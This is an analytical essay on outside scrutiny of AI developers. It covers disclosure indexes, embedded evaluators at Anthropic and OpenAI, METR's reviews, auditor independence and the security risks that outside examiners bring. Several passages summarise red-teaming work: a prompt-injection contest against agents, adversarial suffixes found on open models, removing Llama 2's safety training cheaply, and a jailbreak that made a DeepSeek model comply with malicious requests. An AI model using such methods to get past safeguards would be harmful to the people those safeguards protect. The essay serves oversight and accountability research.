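The index measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true or the conduct good. One question covers what the people who produce training data earn, where they live and what protection they have. A company can earn the point by stating that it doesn't know. That admission would be revealing, but of little use to the labeller in Nairobi. Companies that put more work into their answers also score much better, so a low score can reflect indifference to the index as well as secrecy.

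One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The scores were final by then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. The review was a reasonable precaution, and publishing these details lets readers judge that for themselves.

### Who reads what companies publish?

Published information changes nothing until somebody uses it. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied American and international disclosure rules on subjects from toxic chemicals to company accounts. They described an "action cycle" in which disclosure leads to improvement only if every step happens. People must notice the information, understand it and act differently because of it, for example by complaining or buying something else. The company must then notice their reaction and find it worthwhile to improve.

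The best-known success of disclosure rules is the restaurant hygiene grade. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a letter grade from their latest inspection in the window. Customers see it when choosing where to eat and need no training to understand it. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hygiene scores rose and customers responded to the grades. They also found fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues later attributed that drop to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the numbers before grading began. So even here, the evidence is stronger that disclosure changed behaviour than that it made people healthier.

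A system card fails several of these steps. It is long, and most users never open it. Companies also choose different tests, so even an expert has difficulty comparing two cards. A hospital buying an AI assistant has more reason to read the card, and could refuse to buy until the company answered its questions. The patient in Lisbon can't do that, because he or she isn't the developer's customer. For people in that position, the cycle works only if a journalist, regulator or court acts for them.

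Intermediaries can fix problems in the early steps by making documents easier to use. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 1 December 2026) describes a free library that Tech Policy Press has built from the risk assessments and audits the DSA requires very large services to publish. Readers can connect it to an AI assistant, ask a question in ordinary language, and get passages with links to the exact page.

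Open publication has already made some comparisons easier. In its assessment, Pornhub again rejects site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people to less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, did not accept this and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the service.

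The library matches exact words, so a search for "chatbot" can miss a passage about an "AI companion", and the software that extracts the text makes mistakes in tables and footnotes. The library also can't correct a misleading report. Its documents show how companies and auditors assess risks against the DSA's list, but Scott and Jahangir warn that the documents don't establish whether users are safe. OpenAI will have to write such assessments for ChatGPT once its DSA duties begin in January 2027. A similar library of system cards would be worth building now.

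### Testing without the company's permission

People who don't trust a company's documents can test its product. The best-documented mass attempt took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. Judges accepted 2,702 of their 17,469 conversations (about 15%) as successful. Participants needed no credentials beyond a place at the event, but the companies had agreed to supply the models and knew the date.

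In 2025, the security startup Gray Swan ran a larger contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, mostly by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded. That is only about 3%, but an attacker who can try thousands of times needs to succeed only once. Neither event can show how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because everyone taking part was trying to cause them.

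Independent trackers run the same tests on different companies' models, which makes their results easier to compare than system cards. But the people who run a tracker may have ties to a company it covers. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so a Gray Swan ranking that includes OpenAI would be more convincing if a group without ties to OpenAI reran the tests.

People who test AI systems independently risk losing their accounts or, in theory, being sued, because most companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and others proposed a safe harbour. Companies would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows rules on reporting flaws and protecting users. They would also promise not to suspend such researchers' accounts, and could let universities or other independent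 bodies decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

Companies should make the legal promise, since it would burden them very little. Protecting accounts is harder, because a criminal and a researcher may type the same request. With a model as capable as Astra, exempting anyone who claims to be a researcher would invite attackers. Registering researchers beforehand would solve most of this, but whoever kept the register would decide who could test the model, so testing would no longer be open to everyone.

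American law has been of limited help. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into AI bias and other flaws. It concluded that the obstacles to such research came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from the copyright rule.

### Open weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can ignore terms of service, account bans and filters. They get white-box access without asking anyone. They can also be sure which model they are testing. Tang pointed out that outsiders can't confirm this when a company runs the model for them.

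In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded the weights of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them on its own servers. When testers used a common trick to get past refusals, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Readers have some reason to be suspicious, since the centre belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. But anyone with enough computing power can check its work because the weights are public.

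Open weights can also help people scrutinise closed models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of apparent nonsense that, when added to a forbidden request, made the models answer it. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers had never seen. Companies could then work on defences, but attackers could use the same method.

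The main argument against open weights is that a company can't take them back, even if a tester finds a dangerous ability a month after release. Safeguards inside the model don't solve this, because they can be removed. In 2023, one team showed that it could strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Biologists faced a similar choice when they argued over publishing research on bird flu, but a model is easier to use than a scientific paper.

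When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, there are no central usage logs, so nobody can find out how often criminals used it. A company that releases its weights may also be secretive about everything else. Among companies that publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 in the Transparency Index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

Releasing the weights of a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help would be a reckless way to improve scrutiny, and a confidential audit is better. For weaker models, the benefits of release probably outweigh the harm, if someone first tests the worst that a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI did this before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training a version to be as dangerous in biology and hacking as the company could make it. OpenAI ran that test itself. Outsiders should be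 able to repeat such tests before a release, while the company can still change its mind.

### Does publication reach only specialists?

Critics object that although anyone can check published material, mostly specialists do, and a good deal of evidence supports them. The Transparency Index took a team of researchers a year, and some of the same people wrote the safe-harbour proposal. DEF CON's visitors are mostly security professionals and enthusiasts. The index's first two editions included a question about whether laypeople could understand a company's list of risks, but the 2025 edition has no separate question about this.

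The training data behind image generators is a good test of the objection because outsiders published a tool for searching it. LAION, a German non-profit, had released an index of more than five billion images from the web, which companies used to train image generators. In 2022 a website called Have I Been Trained? let anyone search the index. A Californian artist who uses the name Lapine uploaded a picture of her face and found photographs that her doctor had taken in 2013 for her medical file. She did not need to understand how the models worked. A specialist would have had no reason to look for those photographs and no way to know that she had never agreed to their publication.

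The objection is right that ordinary people depended on the specialists who built the index and the website. But those specialists did not decide what Lapine would look for. Readers of a system card have much less freedom, since it covers only the questions that the company chose to ask.

The five people affected by the imaginary release would have very different chances of finding anything. The subscriber in Berlin can test the product at home. The illustrator in Toronto could search for her drawings if the company published its data as LAION did, but for now she has only a list of domains. The neighbour in Virginia might want to know how much water and electricity the data centre uses, but the Transparency Index covers only the energy and water used in training, and OpenAI disclosed neither. The labeller would not find the terms of the contract with the developer, and the patient would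 not find any report of the attack.

More readable system cards would solve only part of the problem, because companies publish most about the subjects that interest other AI researchers. Legislators could require companies to answer a short list of questions in plain language, and let groups such as labellers, artists and people who live near data centres propose some of the questions. Companies could also publish their domain lists and incident summaries in a standard format, so a newspaper or charity could build a page for searching them in a few days.

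## What happens when the company chooses or pays its examiners?

A developer that won't publish its evidence can still show it to outsiders it chooses. Anthropic and OpenAI began doing this in 2026, giving evaluators workspace, company equipment and access to internal records. These evaluators see far more than readers of a system card, but only because the company has agreed to let them.

A company can capture its examiners without bribing or deceiving anyone, because it has four levers over them.

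The company can influence the findings through its choice of examiner, even if the examiner reports honestly. Suppose ten groups are equally able to examine a model, and five of them expect to find serious problems. If the company picks the group it finds easiest to work with, it will probably choose one of the other five.

A company can pay its examiners. But an evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one developer can't afford to lose that developer, and its staff will know this even if nobody mentions it.

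The company can control what examiners see and what they may repeat. This can mislead even examiners who have no wish to please the company, because they may not know what is missing.

Finally, it can stop giving them access, a threat that it may never need to say aloud.

### What happened to Facebook's researchers

Academics who study social media have dealt with these levers for years. In 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced Social Science One, a partnership to give researchers access to Facebook's data. They planned carefully for two of the levers. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and academics chose the projects. Facebook had no right to approve papers before publication.

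But Facebook still controlled the data. It cited privacy concerns and took so long to release it that in 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. The main dataset arrived in February 2020. It covered about 38 million web addresses that people had shared, with random noise added to the figures to protect users.

In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the dataset Facebook had given researchers with the company's published report on its most widely viewed posts, and found that the figures didn't match. Facebook had told researchers that the data covered everyone, but it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect. It apologised and blamed a technical error, which may well have been the cause, but researchers had already spent months analysing the data. Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had also published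 a report he could check the data against.

For the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) tried a closer collaboration. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of outside academics, who designed studies with Meta's researchers and registered their plans in advance. Meta covered the costs but did not pay the academics, and the lead academics had final control over the papers' content. Only Meta's staff could handle the raw data on individual users.

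In one experiment, some Facebook users saw posts in chronological order for three months, while others kept the usual algorithm. The change reduced the time people spent on Facebook but had no measurable effect on how politically polarised they were.

The project had invited Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison to observe it. He wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", should not be a model for later projects. Meta's staff knew what data the company had, but the academics didn't, so they could not ask for records they had never heard of.

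In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes around the election, some of which reduced the spread of unreliable news. The experiment was sound, but it had compared the time-ordered feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, so its results are weak evidence of what the algorithm does in an ordinary month.

A company can also withdraw access, as Meta did with CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how public posts spread. Meta, then called Facebook, bought it in 2016 and let journalists and researchers use it for free. In 2020 Kevin Roose of the New York Times began using it to publish daily lists of the links that got the most reactions on Facebook, and right-wing commentators usually dominated them. Facebook fairly objected that reactions are not the same as views. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and closed the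 tool in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but only academics and non-profit researchers can apply to use it, so most newsrooms lost access.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

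Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team of evaluators in October. The team is from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. The evaluators will see material that Anthropic considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and will then publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the main terms.

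A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two have described their terms in detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms from Apollo Research.

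| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some researchers | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts |
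| What the company may remove | Material in predefined categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can't publish | Whatever Anthropic removes | What employees say, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results on models that only OpenAI uses |
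| Veto over the findings | No | No general veto | No general veto |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication, which would be harmful if the delay lasted until the company had replaced the model.

The restrictions on Apollo and Transluce are tighter than Altman's promise suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and the academics at Meta lacked that help. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no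 standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce acknowledges that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

The rule on conversations is the most worrying. An engineer might tell Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning. If no document proves this, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo is then allowed to say that OpenAI declined and to explain how this limits its conclusions. That is a real protection, but readers still wouldn't learn what the engineer had said.

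All these arrangements are voluntary, and some evaluators already hope for another. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating for better access while it writes its report on the pilot. It has at least promised to list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its full, uncut report will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is above OpenAI's managers but is still part of the same organisation.

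### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week assessment that autumn, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that made its clients nervous about AI could cost it business even if Anthropic had no objection.

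Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, has a different conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may be fairly independent if it can turn down such an offer, but it is still awkward for it to examine a company that might buy it. The main audience for its findings will also be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

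An examiner that refuses payment can still have other ties to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. He also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

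The last point is correct, and it is the main difference between METR and a bank supervisor, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. But Gyges's conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check is too strong, because METR has already contradicted Anthropic publicly in its reviews.

### What METR's reviews have added

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. Its February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May, with access to some material that Anthropic had not published.

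Opus 4.6 scored so highly on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on asking its staff whether the model could easily do an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives the number of people surveyed as 16.

METR found the survey too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and one person was 6% of the sample of 16. METR's more fundamental objection was that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it, and that this could also be dangerous.

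METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Careful outside review can distinguish between whether a claim is true and whether the company has shown it to be true. A reader of the public report couldn't have made this distinction as well, and a regulator who checked only the conclusion would have missed it.

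METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, along with an account of the differences. It recommended reading the original. This is good practice, because otherwise a company could correct its report just before publication and readers couldn't tell what the reviewer had objected to.

The terms on redaction, the removal of confidential passages, have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. They had started work before the October terms removed the veto. Anthropic made no cuts. After hearing its comments, the reviewers altered some wording and improved a method, but changed none of their conclusions.

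The hardest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November and examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that rapidly improves AI could advance faster than attempts to control it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

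Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely, but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say cuts had been necessary and whether they affected its findings, and it provided a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

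The table helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but not whether the missing evidence supports 1.3 or 3. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. Another expert might have read the same records differently.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),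 METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By publishing that view, METR showed that it was not thoroughly captured by the company it was examining.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the evidence

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepts that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

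Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December, and added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument. METR's six staff answer to METR, while the committee answers to Parliament and, through it, to voters. If Anthropic can safely share a secret with a non-profit, it needs a specific reason not to let a few committee members read it in a secure room. It may have one, since politicians have leaked documents before, but White's letter doesn't include it. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but they can do little to punish a company that refuses.

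### Public forums that companies pay for

Companies can also influence panels of ordinary citizens in these ways. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in the Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with sponsors including Meta and Microsoft. (An AI agent carries out tasks, such as booking a trip, with little supervision.) The Lab used the same format as it had for Colorado's AI law, surveying participants before and after the discussion.

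Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, where many wanted to approve actions before the agent took them. These answers are sensible, and the sponsors could easily use them to design a product.

In this format, the organisers and sponsors, rather than the participants, choose the topic and draft the proposals beforehand, and outside advisers check the briefing for balance. The Lab's methods protect against slanted wording, but participants still can't replace the question. The topic of how agents should behave presupposes that companies will sell them. Participants might have preferred to discuss whether an employer may replace staff with agents, or who pays when an agent empties someone's bank account.

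The sponsors presented the forum as a way to inform how they develop agents. None of them appears to have promised to follow the answers or to explain publicly why it rejected any. That makes the forum's effect nearly impossible to trace. For example, an agent may now ask before making a payment because the forum persuaded the company or because the company's lawyers insisted.

Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr criticised earlier projects of this kind in a 2024 paper for the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, a group of researchers who study such assemblies. They argue that when technology companies sponsor deliberation, they keep control of the agenda and of what happens afterwards. A project can then make a company look democratic without changing its power. This criticism fits the forum on agents well. The forum still had some value for companies that wanted to learn what users will tolerate.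 But it was closer to good market research than to scrutiny, since nobody asked the 503 participants to examine the sponsors' conduct.

Some changes would make a sponsored forum more useful to the public. Participants could choose the subject of one session. A foundation could hold the sponsors' money so that an unwelcome result could not endanger the next forum. Each sponsor could agree in advance to answer every main conclusion in writing within three months.

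### Tripartism

Even regulators find it hard to stay independent of a company's money and wishes. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a remedy called tripartism, which adds a third party to the dealings between a regulator and a company.

1. A company can comply with the spirit of the rules or look for ways round them. A regulator can be flexible or punish every fault.
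2. If they met only once, each would do better by being uncooperative, whatever the other did. The company would evade, the regulator would punish, and both would waste money on disputes. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
3. When they meet repeatedly, they can do better. The regulator stays flexible while the company complies, punishes it when it evades, and forgives it once it complies again.
4. The long relationship and the discretion that make this cooperation possible also make capture easier. The regulator may stay flexible after the company has started to cheat.
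5. Moving officials around or removing their discretion would reduce capture, but would also destroy the useful cooperation.
6. The law should therefore bring in a public-interest group. It should see everything the regulator sees, have a seat at the table when the regulator and the company make a deal, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.
7. The company may try to capture this group as well. Its place should therefore stay open to challengers, who can argue that the present group has become too soft and offer to replace it.

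The sixth step makes the regulator's leniency risky, because if the regulator overlooks a violation, the group will know and can act alone. A group might also be too zealous and sue over trivial matters, but challengers could use that against it too.

METR has only part of this arrangement at Anthropic. It sees a lot of information, but it has no right to sue, no regulator works alongside it, and only Anthropic can replace it with a rival. A country that wanted the full arrangement would first need a regulator with access to the evidence. The EU's AI Office could become one, since it can already demand information from developers.

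Unions come closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's own model, which drew on elected safety representatives in workplaces. A German works council already has all three rights, so it could fill the role for AI that an employer uses on its staff, but not for the release of a model like GPT-6 Astra.

For model releases, the best candidate for the third seat is a non-profit group of accredited specialists, who could understand what the regulator sees better than most groups could. The EU's vetted researchers are a useful starting point, but the group would need a term of perhaps three years, public funding and the right to see whatever the regulator sees about each new model.

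The other routes would then act as a check on the specialists. Staff representatives at the developer could tell them which records exist, so they wouldn't have to guess as the academics at Meta did. If the specialists had to publish their requests, methods and conclusions, a challenger could look for what they had missed, much as Giglietto used a public report to catch Facebook's error. At the end of the term, an oversight jury drawn by lot could hear the present group and its challengers and decide which should have the seat. Without rerunning any tests, jurors could judge who had pressed the company harder.

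The specialists could in turn check the jury's briefing for errors, and tell a union when nothing in the records supported its fears about a system. A weakness of the scheme is that few groups have the skill to compete. If METR held the seat and its only serious rival also depended on the same developers for its other work, the seat would be only nominally open to competition.

### Audits, and who hires the auditor

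The best evidence on more modest remedies, which need no third seat, comes from Gujarat, India. The law there required polluting plants to have regular audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

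Under the old rules, auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limits, and the plants themselves polluted less. The experiment can't show which rule change mattered most, because the researchers changed several together. But it does show that compulsory audits achieve little if the company can choose a lenient auditor.

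| Remedy | What it would change | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed auditors | A regulator could ban a dishonest or incompetent examiner | Hire the most lenient firm with a licence |
| Published assurance levels | Readers would learn how deeply the auditor had looked | Choose a shallow audit |
| Compulsory yearly audits | The developer could no longer end outside scrutiny | Influence the auditor, if it chooses and pays |
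| Pooled funding | No examiner would depend on one developer's fees | Choose the examiner and withhold records |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer could no longer choose its examiner | Withhold records, or lobby the regulator |

Licensing auditors requires a standard to judge them by. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second person could check an auditor's reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. For now, a licence could sensibly cover an auditor's independence, security and record-keeping, but using it to certify one favoured method of testing would be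 a mistake.

Assurance levels deal with part of this problem by showing how much confidence an audit deserves. In their January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, similar to the better outside reviews today. At the second, auditors examine more of the company's non-public information and rely less on its claims. At the highest, auditing would be continuous and would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The upper levels need methods that don't yet exist.

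Such a label would make it harder for a company to present a week of tests as a full audit. Publishing the conditions in a standard form would also help. Transluce plans to do this with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under this requirement, developers can't threaten to end scrutiny altogether, but if they hire the auditors, they will still have the control over selection and payment that distorted the audits in Gujarat. A yearly audit will also miss some releases unless it examines how the company makes its decisions as well as a particular model.

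Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture as its independent evaluator, but also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A simple pool could charge each developer according to the computing power it uses for training. A public body should control the pool, because developers running it together would share an interest in lenient examiners.

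Pooled funding and assignment work best together. An evaluator paid from a pool still has to please the developer if the developer chooses who gets the job, and assignment alone doesn't stop an evaluator from hoping for consulting work from the company afterwards. A two-year ban on such work would help. The regulator could keep a list of qualified groups, assign one by lottery within each speciality, and let the developer object for stated security reasons. If only one group has the necessary skill, the regulator would have to assign that group and publish the group's conflicts of interest.

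### The companies' case for voluntary access

AI companies can reply that voluntary access came sooner than legal access and lets examiners see more. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Europe's vetted researchers are apparently still waiting for data. Transluce will study a model that OpenAI uses only internally and read the model's raw reasoning, and the European researchers are unlikely ever to do either.

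Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. Outsiders would miss the same problem if the law gave them a right to test only finished products.

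The reply is therefore a good reason to keep voluntary programmes running while legislators work, but a weak argument against passing a law. According to NPR, Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field and Anthropic had said it would let evaluators in. A company that grants access under pressure may withdraw it when the pressure fades, as CrowdTangle's users found. A law could also set a minimum for every developer, including those that have never invited anyone, and leave companies free to offer more.

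Anthropic had aimed to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Its most useful offer would be to let someone else decide which findings are too sensitive to publish.

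## What security risks do outsiders bring, and how far can they be reduced?

Anyone who examines a developer's evidence could leak it, sell it or have it stolen. The harm would depend on what they had seen. Stolen model weights could help criminals for years, while a leaked summary of test scores might only embarrass the company.

| What could go wrong | Citizen panel | Accredited researchers | Unions and works councils | Open publication |
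|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Very unlikely, as members don't need them | Possible if they test the inside of the model | Very unlikely | Anyone can copy open weights |
| Dangerous findings spread, such as a way past the filters | Unlikely if briefings leave out working details | A serious risk | Unlikely | Nobody can recall them |
| Attackers learn of software flaws before anyone fixes them | Unlikely, for the same reason | A serious risk | Unlikely | Serious if the company publishes too early |
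| Someone misuses users' data | Small, if members see only a few examples | The main risk | Mostly limited to staff records | Serious if readers can work out who the users are |
| Secret test questions end up in training data | Small | Possible | Possible, as Detroit Edison feared with its aptitude tests | Very likely in time |

Evaluators invited by a company pose the same risks as accredited researchers, often with deeper access. An evaluator that runs its private test questions on a developer's servers also risks leaking them to the developer. If the developer later trains on those questions, its next model could score well without being any safer.

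### How much risk do a dozen people add?

Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody in a group of *n* people leaks that year is 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Expected number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.02 |
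| 12 | 5.8% | 0.06 |
| 40 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 15 |

The table is a reason to show the most sensitive files to three or four members of a citizen panel instead of all 40. Stricter vetting might lower the 0.5%, but it could also make the panel less typical of the public.

A developer with 3,000 staff who have the same access could expect 15 leaks a year from them, compared with 0.06 from a dozen outsiders. On these figures, the outsiders would increase leaks by 0.4%.

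This comparison understates the risk from outsiders, because a sensible company wouldn't let all 3,000 employees see everything. If only 50 employees can open a particular file, adding the 12 outsiders raises the expected number of leaks by about a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.31. The 0.5% is also an assumption, and outsiders may be more careless than staff. If they were ten times as likely to leak, the chance of at least one leak among the 12 would be 46%.

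The calculation also treats leaks as random accidents, but a foreign intelligence service would look for the easiest target, which might well be a small non-profit. One break-in there could expose everything that all 12 people had seen, so their risks are not independent.

METR (2026) has disclosed two incidents that show how this could happen. In March 2026, attackers found a server that a METR researcher had set up outside the organization's own systems, and stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. They used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks before METR stopped them. METR was slow to notice partly because its ordinary tests also use a lot of computing.

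In May, hackers probed METR's public websites, possibly seeking access to the most advanced models. One site had a bug that could have given them unpublished test data, including some data from sensitive models, which METR had put in the wrong database by mistake. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR believes the hackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

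### Cambridge Analytica

People who want to keep outsiders away from company data often cite Cambridge Analytica. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used his own company to run a personality quiz as a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that the quiz might have gathered information on up to 87 million people. Users were told that the app would not download anything that identified them, but it collected their Facebook IDs.

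Kogan's company broke Facebook's rules for apps by passing data to the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that hoped to target American voters by personality. After the Guardian reported this in December 2015, Facebook removed the app and asked the people involved to certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not properly check that they had or tell the affected users.

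In March 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, described the operation to the Observer and the New York Times, which reported that copies of the data still existed. Cambridge Analytica closed within two months. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a wider privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The British data regulator later found that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used common techniques, so it may have influenced voters less than it told its clients.

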